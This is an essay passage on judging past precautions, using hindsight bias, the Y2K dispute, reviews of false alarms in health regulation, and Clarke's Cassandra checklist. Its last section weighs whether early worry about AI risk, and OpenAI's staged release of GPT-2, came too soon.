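A legal experiment, *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995), more directly tested how people judge precautions. Stanford students heard a half-hour tape about a city with a new drawbridge. For $100,000 a year, the city could employ an operator in winter to raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to dam the river. A flood would do $1 million of damage, so the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10 percent. Of the 25 students who heard the case as a planning hearing, before any flood, 24 percent wanted to hire the operator. The other 51 heard nearly the same evidence as a trial after a flood, and 57 percent thought the city should have hired one. In about half of these trials, the judge warned against hindsight and asked the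 students to imagine other outcomes, but this made almost no difference. Some of the gap may come from the setting, since a trial encourages people to assign blame, but governments that ignore a warning often face similar inquiries.

Hindsight also hides what prevention would have cost. Yudkowsky's essay *Hindsight bias* uses the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose loss investigators traced to a rubber seal that stiffened in the cold. Engineers had seen signs of trouble with the seals. But to be sure of catching that fault, NASA would have had to act on every warning that looked equally serious beforehand, so the cost of preventing the disaster should be counted as the cost of acting on all of them.

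### Judging a decision by its luck

People can know the right probability and still judge a decision by how it turned out. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it killed 8 percent of patients. Students knew this risk in both versions of the case, yet they gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven such pairs, decisions that turned out well scored 0.7 points higher on average.

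The heart case was first tested on only twenty students. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated it with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The effect was larger, and it appeared even among people who said outcomes shouldn't count.

This outcome bias distorts judgments of both errors. If a disaster has a 10 percent chance of happening, then nine times in ten it won't happen, and a government that ignored the risk will look prudent while one that paid for protection will look wasteful.

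Outcomes are fair evidence, though, when nobody knows how good the original estimate was. *Hindsight Evidence*, a law review article, criticises courts for not considering this systematically. Suppose an agency puts the chance of a flood next year at 1 in 1,000, and an outsider thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the true figure is 1 in 10. If the flood comes, the outsider should use Bayes' theorem to raise that 10 percent to 92 percent. If it doesn't, the 10 percent should fall only to about 9. One disaster can therefore be much stronger evidence that people underrated a danger than one quiet year is that they overrated it.

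### When nobody is left to look back

After an extinction, nobody is left to recognise the mistake. In *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox*, Kind (2025) imagines one civilisation that tracks and deflects asteroids and another that ignores them. The first can see that its precautions work, but the second also thinks its policy works until an asteroid destroys it. Kind concludes that people should be suspicious when neglecting an existential risk seems to have worked.

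Suppose 1,000 civilisations ignore a danger that has a 10 percent chance of destroying each of them, and another 1,000 pay for complete protection. About 900 of the first group will survive and be pleased with the money they saved. All of the second group will survive, but about 900 of them would have survived without paying. If there is no visible sign that the danger was held off, the other 100 will also think they paid for nothing. Survivors will therefore be able to cite examples of wasted precaution, but never their own fatal neglect. Survival can still be evidence that a danger is small, as Thomas argues, but it doesn't show that ignoring the danger was wise.

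### The year 2000 bug

People still disagree about whether the work to fix the year 2000 bug, or Y2K, was needless or successful. Programmers had long stored years as two digits to save space, a habit that went back to punch cards, which held only 80 characters. In 2000, a computer might read "00" as 1900 and get interest payments, ages or expiry dates wrong. According to an oral history by Columbia Engineering, a British shop's computer in the late 1980s rejected tinned meat with a use-by date of January 2000 as more than 80 years old.

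The Canadian programmer Peter de Jager noticed the Y2K problem in 1978, but his boss told him to relax because somebody would fix it within 22 years. De Jager's 1993 article "Doomsday 2000" brought it wide attention. Repairs were slow because a bank might have more than 50,000 programs that passed dates to one another. Where four-digit years wouldn't fit, programmers could tell a computer to treat 00 to 50 as the 2000s and 51 to 99 as the 1900s, according to The Conversation. People worried most about chips built into equipment such as lifts and navigation systems, which were hard to reprogram.

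President Clinton set up a council on the Y2K problem in February 1998, and other English-speaking countries ran similar programmes. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004) cites estimates of A$12 billion spent in Australia and as much as US$500 billion worldwide, though other estimates are closer to US$300 billion. Soon after midnight on 1 January 2000, the worst failure reported so far in Australia or New Zealand was a bus ticket machine that printed the wrong date.

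#### The case that most of it was wasted

John Quiggin, an Australian economist who had publicly doubted the danger beforehand, argues that most of the money was wasted. Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999. Italians repaired only critical systems, and most advocates of a serious effort thought even that work inadequate. Eastern Europe did almost nothing. Some Western governments and business groups advised against travel to these countries, but none of them had serious trouble.

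Many small American firms were also unprepared, and few reported failures. Clinton's council explained that businesses tended not to report faults they could fix quickly. In surveys before 2000, more than 70 percent of companies said they had already had Y2K faults, and the public had noticed almost none of them. Quiggin infers that most small firms had successfully used "fix on failure", and that this would have been enough everywhere except in a few critical systems. He also thinks the fear about built-in chips was misplaced, because changing a battery would reset a chip's date, so any device that depended on the date would already have failed.

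The evidence from 1999 is especially important because it was available in time to change the decision. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year in 1999, so their computers were already handling the new dates. Gartner, a consultancy that had done much to publicise the danger, expected 35 percent of failures to occur in 1999 and about twice as many to follow. Nobody reported a critical failure that year, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero. This evidence made the predicted cascade of failures very unlikely, though it couldn't rule out a handful. If there were going to be seven critical failures in total, each with a 35 percent chance of happening in 1999, there would still have been a 5 percent chance of seeing none that year (0.65⁷).

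#### The case that it worked

Defenders reply that the unprepared benefited from other people's work. The Conversation argues that software patches spread worldwide and protected those who had done nothing, and that code reviews and exercises found real faults. In the comments on Quiggin's *Y2K*, a blog post marking the 25th anniversary, a software engineer recalls finding faults that would have affected laboratories testing samples from millions of patients in Queensland. A breakdown would have been serious because the samples were perishable and some tests were urgent. De Jager adds that no bank would have told the newspapers about a failure, since the news might have caused a run.

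Some of the defenders' evidence also supports Quiggin. In the oral history, a manager at the retailer Ace Hardware recalls that when midnight reached a store in Saipan, in the western Pacific, a customer display showed the year as 1900. His staff sent a correction to all their stores before midnight reached the United States. The staff were well prepared, but they fixed this fault only after it appeared. Martyn Thomas, who led Deloitte's international work on the bug, says he was fairly confident by the end of 1999 because there had been no surge in failures, though he still filled his baths with water.

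Fix on failure works only if somebody notices the failure. From January 2000, a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Staff didn't find the fault until May.

#### What separates the two accounts

Both sides accept that large organisations fixed many faults and that little went wrong, so neither fact can settle the dispute. The best evidence comes from places that had similar computers but did much less to fix them. Patches written elsewhere could have protected their commercial software, but not the programs that Italian companies and ministries wrote for themselves. If those programs had been as dangerous as people feared, Italy should have had visible trouble. Quiggin also rejects the idea that less advanced countries were safer, because old computers and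 programs were the most likely to have the fault. He asks why Australia didn't rely on other people's patches too, if that was enough. That is a fair question for Australia, but not every country could have done so, because somebody had to write the patches.

The comparison is strong evidence against checking everything, down to fax machines and microwave ovens. It doesn't show that repairing critical systems was wasteful, because Italy repaired those too, and Quiggin accepts that they deserved the effort. It seems likely that most of the money was wasted, but nobody can be sure without knowing how much went to critical systems.

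Investigators could have tested the question directly by running unrepaired copies of old programs with the clock set forward and counting the failures that would have stopped an essential service. Australia's only official report was 17 pages long and did not try to compare costs with benefits. In his anniversary post, Quiggin writes that hardly anyone has changed their mind since.

Phillimore and Davison (2002), in *A precautionary tale*, see the response to Y2K as an application of the precautionary principle. They were surprised that it was supported by governments and corporations that routinely opposed precaution against global warming. The most common defence of the spending was that it was worthwhile "just to be on the safe side", which would justify almost any amount. Companies may have been more willing to act on Y2K because the losses would have been their own. De Jager, who compares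 himself with the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg, thinks his task was easier because the danger he warned about had a specific date.

### Who gets the blame

Quiggin attributes the spending mainly to managers' incentive to avoid blame. A manager who argued for fixing faults as they appeared would get little credit for the savings but would be blamed for any serious breakdown. A manager who repaired everything was safe, because if nothing failed, the repairs could be credited. Lawsuits added to the pressure, especially in the United States, where juries had been harsh on organisations that disregarded a small known risk. The drawbridge experiment suggests that hindsight would have made juries even harsher.

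Suppose a firm can pay $1 million for a repair that is certain to prevent a $5 million failure. The firm breaks even if the probability of failure is 20 percent. But if its computer manager would get a $5,000 bonus for saving the $1 million and lose a job worth $500,000 if the system failed, the manager breaks even at 1 percent. At any probability between those two, the manager will recommend a repair that the firm shouldn't buy.

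De Jager argues that companies would not have spent billions because of one scary essay, and that they paid because they checked their systems and found he was right. Quiggin's argument weakens that inference, since managers had reason to spend the money regardless of what they found, but it doesn't show that the repairs were unnecessary.

People who raise the alarm can also be blamed. De Jager says people laughed at him at first and later called him a fearmonger. David Sencer lost his job as director of the Center for Disease Control in 1977, after the swine flu programme. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for spreading false information after he warned colleagues about the illness that became known as COVID-19. People who raise the alarm seem most likely to be blamed when the precaution has visible victims, as in Sencer's case, or when the warning embarrasses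 the authorities, as in Li's.

In the Italian city of L'Aquila, people got into trouble both for warning of an earthquake and for failing to warn of one. Early in 2009, a technician named Giampaolo Giuliani predicted an earthquake from measurements of radon gas, a method that seismologists don't consider reliable, and officials reported him to the police for causing alarm. An earthquake that April killed about 300 people. In 2012, a court sentenced six scientists and a former official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public. In *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias*, Bernstein and colleagues (2016) attribute the verdict to hindsight. Hindsight may not fully explain it, because prosecutors also objected to reassurances the public had received before the earthquake. Higher courts later cleared the scientists and reduced the official's sentence.

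Fear of blame may lead to too much spending on dangers with a near and definite date, such as Y2K, but too little on distant existential risks. A manager who ignored the Y2K bug would have had to answer within weeks for any failure. An official who ignores a danger several decades away will probably have retired before anyone knows the result, and after extinction nobody can hold anyone to account. Companies that would lose money from restrictions, however, can complain immediately.

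To counter groupthink, Quiggin suggests appointing official sceptics, like the "devil's advocate" who used to argue against candidates for sainthood in the Catholic Church. For distant dangers, governments may instead need someone to argue against complacency.

### A test for past precautions

To judge a past precaution fairly, we can start by comparing places that took it with places that faced a similar danger but didn't. The comparison can mislead if protection spread from one to the other, as software patches did, or if the places that did less also had less to lose. The comparison also depends on exactly what each place did. Italy's experience can show whether it was worth repairing minor systems, but not what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything.

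Investigators can also look for near misses. When people avert a real danger, it often leaves signs, such as a high-water mark on a levee or a software fault that would have shut down a hospital laboratory. All large programs contain faults, so investigators need to know how many would have done serious harm and how quickly someone could have fixed them. If a careful search finds no near misses, the precaution was probably needless, unless it removed the danger so early that there was nothing left to find.

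Whether the decision was sound depends on what people could have known when they made it. Fischhoff's review finds that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but helping them reconstruct past perspectives might reduce it. One way to do this is to read only documents written before the outcome, including warnings of disasters that never happened, and estimate the probability of disaster they supported. If that was above the break-even probability, the precaution was a reasonable choice, however it turned out. Decision-makers can make this much easier by writing down their estimates when they decide.

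Whether a precaution looks justified afterwards may depend on when it was taken. Checking ordinary office computers for Y2K faults was easier to defend in early 1998, when nobody knew what the bug would do, than in late 1999, after computers had handled dates in 2000 for months without serious trouble.

Investigators of existential risk have no second humanity to compare with ours, but they can compare smaller units, such as laboratories with and without a particular safety rule, and look for near misses. In September 1983, sunlight reflected from clouds caused a Soviet early-warning system to report American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the alarm was false. The incident is good evidence that a nuclear war could start by accident, but one near miss can't establish how likely that was.

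## What reviews of past warnings have found

Judging even one past precaution fairly takes a lot of work, and only a few researchers have tried to assess dozens of old warnings at once. Their results seem to conflict. One review found that only 4 of 88 alleged cases of needless regulation were real, while another found that 13 of 31 public health alarms were false.

### The search for needless regulation

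The European Environment Agency's first volume of late lessons, published in 2001, covered only dangers that governments had neglected, such as asbestos. Its editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable ones. For *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) collected 88 alleged cases by interviewing experts and searching the writings of people who believed they had found some. Hansen and Tickner presented the results again in the agency's 2013 volume.

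A case counted as a false positive only if authorities had taken measures, such as a ban or a compulsory label, against a suspected risk, and later evidence showed with "high confidence" (at least 67 percent) that the activity did not pose that risk. The researchers relied on the verdicts of international bodies where they could find them, then on those of national agencies. If they found neither, they read the scientific literature themselves.

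| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The jury is still out | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government acted on the alarm | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| The regulation was needless | 4 | Saccharin |

Besides saccharin, the needless regulations were the swine flu programme of 1976, the American limits on irradiated food, and the response to Southern corn leaf blight, a fungus that destroyed about 15 percent of the American maize crop in 1970. Expecting another bad year, the Department of Agriculture decided in 1971 to have more maize planted. The blight returned but did far less damage, probably because the weather had changed. It seems harsh to call this a false alarm, because the danger was real and the department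 had prepared for a loss that turned out to be small.

### What the 88 cases can show

The critics' own examples count strongly against them. They were free to choose their best examples of imaginary dangers, and they chose global warming, the destruction of the ozone layer, and lung cancer from second-hand smoke, all of which are real.

Hansen and Tickner conclude more broadly that the fear of false positives is "misplaced" and that such cases are "few and far between as compared to false negatives". But the 88 cases are not a sample of all regulations, and the agency's editors chose their cases because governments had neglected the dangers. Two collections made in such different ways can't show which error is more common.

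The result also depends heavily on the undecided cases. Proving that something is harmless is very hard. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its category for things that probably don't cause cancer in humans. A regulated chemical that is 60 percent likely to be harmless counts as undecided. Apart from the 24 cases excluded on other grounds, there are 28 real risks, 4 needless regulations and 32 undecided cases. Needless regulations make up one in eight of the decided cases. If half of the undecided ones also proved harmless, the share would rise to 31 percent, and if all of them did, to 56 percent. The last two figures are probably too high, because governments had done little or nothing about some of the undecided risks.

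A real risk can also attract far too much regulation. Acid rain was on the critics' list, but Hansen and Tickner reasonably class it as a real risk. An American government assessment in 1996 found that it had damaged high-altitude spruce and fir forests, though most forests were not known to have suffered. That finding doesn't settle whether the controls were worth their cost, and critics of precaution object to excessive rules for minor risks as well as imaginary ones.

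Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the researchers were too quick to call risks real. By his account, they sometimes treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and statistical associations as proven causes. In a dioxin case, they accepted assumptions about how much contaminated soil children swallow as evidence of a real danger. Such criteria could make a nonexistent risk look real, which might explain why they found so few false positives. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases slightly differently, but remain confident that genuine false positives are rare.

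They also applied their definition unevenly. They rejected seven cases because the activity posed a risk other than the one officials originally suspected, although the definition covers only the suspected risk. For food irradiation, however, they couldn't rule out dangers to workers or from terrorists, so they considered only the health of consumers and on that basis counted the restrictions as needless.

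One of their explanations for the low number of needless rules undermines their conclusion. They suggest that regulators usually demand strong evidence before acting, and so make few needless rules but miss many real dangers. If so, the number is low because the threshold for acting was high. The precautionary principle would lower that threshold, and the record of officials who were trying hard to avoid needless rules can't show how many more there would be.

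Hansen and Tickner also argue that over-regulation "can be quickly caught". The swine flu and maize programmes did end within about a year, but the saccharin warning lasted 23 years, and the Food and Drug Administration took more than a decade to approve new uses of irradiation.

### Mazur's 31 alarms

The sociologist Allan Mazur studied warnings whether or not governments had acted on them. He took 31 American controversies from 1948 to 1971 from an earlier collection by Edward Lawless, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's 2004 book of the same name. He chose old cases because later research had changed the verdict on many of them. Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (2004) lists thalidomide, asbestos, DDT, X-rays and the storage of radioactive waste among the cases. Mazur judged 18 of the warnings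 true and 13 false.

He then looked for signs that people could have used at the time. The best was the warning's source. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or campaigners. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared on their own than if the news was already full of other health scares. The amount of coverage made no difference, and neither did hype by journalists or their sources.

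Mazur's signs can mislead badly, as the controversy over DDT shows. Rachel Carson, who warned about the pesticide in *Silent Spring* (1962), was a writer with some scientific training but no post at a research institution. Her readers also remembered two recent scares, one about weedkiller on cranberries and the other about thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. Both signs counted against Carson's warning, but Mazur classed it as true.

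Thirty-one cases are also very few. Even if they had been chosen at random, the true share of valid warnings could easily have been anywhere between 40 and 75 percent. With so few cases, Mazur could also have missed a moderate link between hype and error. He tested the signs on the same cases in which he found them, so they would probably work less well on new warnings. The finding about sources is the most believable because it has an obvious explanation. Researchers usually have to show their evidence to other researchers before they publish.

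### Why the totals differ

Mazur judged 42 percent of alarms false, while Hansen and Tickner accepted only 5 percent of their cases as false positives, even though those cases came from people who were looking for false alarms. The figures differ mainly because Hansen and Tickner counted needless regulations. A false alarm qualifies as a needless regulation only if a government acts on it and scientists later agree that there was no danger.

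Hansen and Tickner's list attributes seven alleged false positives to Mazur's book, and they accepted none as genuine. Governments had never regulated two of them, Chemical Mace and laundry detergents. One involved a trade-off between risks, another involved risks besides the disputed one, and the cranberry scare was undecided. The two reviews clearly disagreed about the danger itself only for mercury in fish and the flavouring monosodium glutamate (MSG), which Hansen and Tickner considered real risks. Their verdict on MSG is open to question, since the Food and Drug Administration regards it as generally safe.

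A count of regulations is more useful to someone who worries about needless bans, but a false alarm can do harm without any ban, as the MMR scare did. In 1998 a small study of 12 children suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Many British parents refused the vaccine, but health agencies kept recommending it, so Hansen and Tickner excluded the case. They note that the later mumps outbreak mostly affected young adults who had missed the vaccine for other reasons. But the refusals helped measles return, and by 2008 it was spreading continuously in England and Wales again.

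Neither review gives the share of all warnings that prove true. Lawless collected controversies that had become famous, and Hansen and Tickner's sources collected embarrassing ones. Neither includes warnings that nobody noticed. To measure the share, researchers would have to list every warning published in, say, 1980 and then check how each one turned out. The AI Impacts survey doesn't provide it either, because it scored how far ahead people had acted, not whether they were right.

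### The case against relying on these counts

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky saw much of the same history as a record of overreaction. Hansen and Tickner dispute many of his examples. They list him as a source for seven cases and judge five of those risks real, including acid rain and global warming. Wildavsky was plainly wrong about global warming, which weakens his claim that most such scares were baseless.

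His more general argument doesn't depend on those examples. He thought that precaution stifles innovation and that societies become safer largely by trying things and correcting what goes wrong. If a rule prevents someone from inventing a useful drug, no patient knows to complain, and the loss never appears on a list of false positives. Hansen and Tickner reply that the four needless regulations they found encouraged innovation. Doubts about saccharin made room for other sweeteners, for example, and the blight led to research on genetic diversity in crops. But they don't compare these gains with what the same people and money might otherwise have produced. Wildavsky's argument is much weaker for existential risks, where people can't correct what goes wrong.

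Sunstein argues that precautions carry risks of their own, so he would also want the count to reflect any harm from the six cases that Hansen and Tickner set aside as trade-offs. One concerned toxins in breast milk. Even if the toxins are real, mothers who stop breastfeeding out of fear may expose their babies to more illness. Similarly, according to a National Academies report, caution in general protects people only if it has no large opportunity costs and creates no significant new risks.

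Hansen and Tickner make a good case that critics exaggerate how many feared dangers were imaginary, but they don't show that needless precaution is rare or cheap.

### The same causes can produce both errors

In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Walker and Akan Malici divided American presidents' foreign-policy mistakes into omissions (doing too little too late) and commissions (doing too much too soon). Both kinds can come from misjudging the threat or choosing the wrong response. Timing can be a separate problem, because an attack is easier to predict a few hours ahead than six months ahead, but with only hours left there are few ways to prevent it.

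Six well-known failures from the early 21st century suggest that the two errors often have the same causes.

| Event | Error | What misled officials |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Too little | Terrorism seemed under control after police caught the bombers of 1993 |
| Invasion of Iraq, 2003 | Too much | British leaders thought Kosovo had shown that force could change a regime |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | Too little | Central banks had coped well with the dot-com crash |
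| Swine flu, 2009 | Too much | Experts had prepared for a much deadlier bird flu |
| Icelandic ash cloud, 2010 | Too much | Aviation rules told pilots to avoid ash in any concentration |
| Russia's aggression against Ukraine, 2014 | Too little | The European Union was following a plan modelled on its earlier expansion |

In most of these cases, officials applied a vivid lesson from the past to a situation that only looked similar. They had become complacent after successes and jumpy after failures. A missed warning can therefore lead to an overreaction next time, as people who were ignored before the disaster gain influence, even if they are more pessimistic than their colleagues but no better at forecasting.

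Narrow responsibilities also contributed to both errors. Before September 2001, neither the FBI nor the CIA was fully responsible for dealing with foreign terrorists inside the United States. During the 2010 volcanic eruption, aviation authorities were responsible for safety but not for the cost of closing airspace. Flights fell by more than 80 percent within three days, disrupting travel for 10 million passengers and costing the industry over $1.7 billion. Five days after the eruption, the authorities began to allow flights through thinner ash. Officials' own preferences also played a part. The new American administration in 2001 had priorities other than al-Qaeda, and many people planning the Iraq war wanted it to go ahead.

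These explanations are plausible, but they come from a handful of notorious failures. Officials who respond well may also rely on recent lessons, work in separate agencies and have strong preferences. Without studying successes too, nobody can tell how much any of these causes raises the chance of a mistake. One of the cases may not even have been a failure, since it was arguably sensible to close airspace for a few days while engineers worked out how much ash a jet engine can survive.

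### A checklist for finding prophets

In *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke, who ran counter-terrorism policy at the White House before September 2001, and R. P. Eddy, a former National Security Council official, offer a checklist meant to help recognise true warnings in advance. They call an expert who correctly predicts a disaster and is ignored a Cassandra, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. The checklist, the "Cassandra coefficient", has 24 factors grouped under the warning, the decision-makers, the person giving the warning and the critics. Garber (2017), in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, stresses that it is a guide for an analyst's judgment and not a formula.

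The factors include whether the predicted event has ever happened before, whether anyone is clearly responsible for acting, and whether the warner has an off-putting personality. Clarke told an audience at MIT that the warner should be a recognised expert who works from data, according to MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*. He said true Cassandras typically show their data to other experts and ask to be proved wrong, but nobody can prove them wrong.

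The book's first half covers seven past warnings, and in an interview with Big Think, Clarke described all seven people who gave them as Cassandras "who were right". One was Ivor van Heerden, a Louisiana scientist whose models showed that New Orleans's levees couldn't withstand a powerful hurricane. Another was Robert Ford, the American ambassador to Syria, who foresaw that terrorists might take over large cities there. Such cases can show why people ignored good warnings, but learning to tell good warnings from bad ones requires a comparison with experts who were wrong.

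Suppose that 1 in 100 expert warnings of disaster is true, and that 95 percent of the experts who are right have solid data. If half of the experts who are wrong also have solid data, seeing the data raises the chance that a warning is true from 1 percent to only 1.9 percent. If just a tenth of them do, it raises the chance to almost 9 percent. The value of the checklist therefore depends on how often experts who are wrong have solid data. Clarke and Eddy's seven cases give no idea of that, though they give some idea of how often experts who are right have it.

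Some warnings will also prove right by luck. A reader of *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke's essay in The Pennsylvania Gazette, remarked that he could predict a severe downturn for every major city in the world and be right about a few. If 1,000 analysts each warn that a different company will collapse, and 1 percent of those companies do, ten analysts will seem to have foreseen a collapse even if none of them knew anything. In Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018), a professional investor says he ignores most such warnings because the correct ones look too much like the mistaken ones.

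He also tried the checklist on one of the book's own cases, Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. The person who gave the warning scored high, the decision-makers moderate, and the warning and its critics low, so he would have given the case fairly low priority. The other warnings he tried, including one about al-Qaeda in the late 1990s and a joke warning about "dihydrogen monoxide" (water), all came out as "maybe". These were one reader's subjective judgments, but the checklist depends on such judgments, so it has to work for readers like him.

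The banking analyst Meredith Whitney is a better test case because she gave two famous warnings, one right and one wrong. Clarke and Eddy include her among their seven for foreseeing Citigroup's near-collapse in 2008. In December 2010 she predicted 50 to 100 sizable defaults by American cities and states, worth hundreds of billions of dollars, many of them within a year. Investors pulled out of municipal bonds and cities had to pay more to borrow, but defaults in 2011 came to less than $1 billion, according to CNNMoney's *Municipal bond meltdown*. Whitney's expertise and reputation were, if anything, greater the second time, so judging the warnings by who gave them would have made the false one seem at least as credible as the true one.

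Clarke's own choice of warnings raises similar doubts. At MIT he said that the sea could rise by 6 to 9 metres by 2050 or 2075. Even the mildest version, 6 metres by 2075, would require the sea to rise by an average of about 10 centimetres a year from 2017, more than twenty times the recent rate. He relied on the climate scientist James Hansen, who correctly warned of global warming in the 1980s and is the kind of expert the checklist favours.

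Mazur and Clarke both count scientific expertise as a mark of a true warning. But Mazur's best sign was ordinary research at a recognised institution, while Clarke looks for outliers whom other experts reject. Mazur has the better evidence because he also studied false alarms. Still, some outliers are right, and a government could investigate their warnings cheaply. Clarke and Eddy propose a small National Warning Office in the White House to look for disasters that no other agency is watching. Bayesian Investor thinks it would be worth trying but doubts it would make much difference.

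### What carries over to existential risk

Almost all of these reviews concern harms that people could eventually count. Doctors can compare workers who breathed asbestos with workers who didn't, and Whitney's predictions took only a year to test. Nobody can run a comparable test on human extinction. As long as a ban on mirror bacteria worked, Hansen and Tickner's rules would probably leave undecided whether it had been needed, because proving the bacteria harmless might require making some.

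The totals don't apply to such dangers either. Mazur's 58 percent can't be used as the chance that a warning of extinction is true. Many chemicals had already poisoned people when his cases began, so a new warning about a chemical was believable from the start, whereas no technology has ever caused human extinction.

Signs of a true warning might still help, but they would matter less. If a reputable scientific source doubles the chance that a warning is true, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, that should change a decision only if the precaution's break-even probability lies between those figures. The break-even probabilities in the earlier examples, 1 in 8,000 for the government and 1 in 40 for the philanthropist, both fall outside that range. Clarke's "prove me wrong" test is least useful here, since a false warning about something nobody has observed can be hard to disprove. It would be better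 to ask warners what evidence would change their minds.

Findings about how people treat warnings should carry over better, because officials and journalists are likely to behave similarly whatever the danger. In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) found that forecasts of climate catastrophe got less attention online if they mentioned uncertainty, and that scientists mentioned it far more often than other people did. Anyone who judges a danger by its best-known forecasts is therefore likely to see a disproportionate number of confident ones from non-scientists.

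Hansen and Tickner's most useful finding for existential risk may be that people lose little from a needless precaution when they have a good alternative, as they did with irradiated food. They would lose far more by giving up a technology with no substitute over a danger that turned out to be imaginary.

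## Whether worry about AI came too early

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said he didn't try to stop AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't try to fight overpopulation on Mars. He allowed that people might colonise and overcrowd Mars in a few hundred years, but said "it's just not productive to work on that right now" (quoted in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*). In an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he saw no realistic path from the systems his colleagues were building to the dangers that Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking described. He repeated the Mars comparison at a conference the next year, but he did expect robots to put people out of work, according to Higginbotham (2016) in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*.

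Ng claimed that the danger was centuries away and that early work on it would achieve nothing. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, replied most fully in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that preparation needs lead time, since nobody would propose waiting forty-nine years to act on an asteroid due to hit Earth in fifty. He also disputed Ng's comparison with Mars. Companies were already spending billions to build machines as capable as people, so Russell thought a closer comparison would be a project to move everyone to Mars without asking what they would breathe there.

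In 2016, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked 80 prominent AI researchers when they expected superintelligence, meaning AI far cleverer than the best human minds in practically every field. None expected it within 10 years, 7.5 percent said 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent said longer, and 25 percent said never. Etzioni took this as evidence that experts saw no threat, but he had asked about dates, and someone who expects superintelligence in 30 years may be very worried about it. Dafoe and Russell (2016) replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the danger came from deploying, perhaps irreversibly, something more intelligent than the people who set its objectives. They pointed out that the mathematician Norbert Wiener had described that problem in 1960 and nobody had solved it. A problem still unsolved after 56 years of occasional attention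 could easily need more than 25 years of lead time.

Etzioni's respondents were right about the first ten years, which ended in 2026 without superintelligence. Ng's claim that early work was unproductive has held up less well. In 2017 Paul Christiano, a researcher worried about AI risk, and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human judgments of which of two video clips looked better. Training on human preferences later became a standard step in making chatbots and made them far more useful, which helped start the commercial race that many of the same people now fear.

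### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It published a small version first, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics accused the company of seeking publicity, and people have cited the episode ever since as an example of a false alarm.

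OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 is a weak example for dismissing existential risk, because OpenAI never suggested that the model threatened humanity. Its warning about spam and fake news was probably false for GPT-2 and premature for language models in general, since much better models now write convincing scams. In August 2019 two graduate students published a replica, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, and OpenAI still found no strong evidence of misuse in the following months. An absence of misuse would have proved little while few people could use the model, but because it continued after the replica came out, the delay seems to have prevented very little.

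The delay also did very little harm. Researchers waited nine months for a model that most of them could do without, and used some of that time to test how well people and software could recognise its output. If the delay did any greater harm, it was to OpenAI's credibility, but nobody has measured that.

### How the forecasts moved

Since 2015, forecasters have come to expect advanced AI much sooner. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, collects estimates made by several methods. Most concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the report defines roughly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.

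| Forecast | Earlier median | Later median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, for machines that match or beat people at most or all tasks | 2060 (asked in 2022) | 2047 (asked in 2023) |
| AI researchers, for full automation of labour | 2164 (asked in 2022) | 2116 (asked in 2023) |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting site, for AGI | About 2070 (in 2020) | About 2033 (in early 2026) |

The shift towards earlier forecasts is more reliable than the dates themselves. Forecasters have often put AGI 15 to 25 years away, whenever they were asked. But if a forecast always stays 20 years away, the predicted date gets a year later every year, and the researchers' median date moved 13 years earlier in a single year. The dates are less reliable because the researchers' answers depend heavily on the wording. They put the automation of all labour 69 years after the arrival of machines that could do the work.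 Metaculus also sets an easier test for AGI than many definitions do.

RAND discloses that language models did the primary drafting of its report, while human researchers directed them, checked facts and revised the text. This may explain some inconsistencies. The row for machines that match or beat people is vague because the report defines that milestone in one place as outperforming humans at every task, and in another as working in most professions as well as a typical person. The drafting method is no reason to doubt the dates, which come from earlier surveys.

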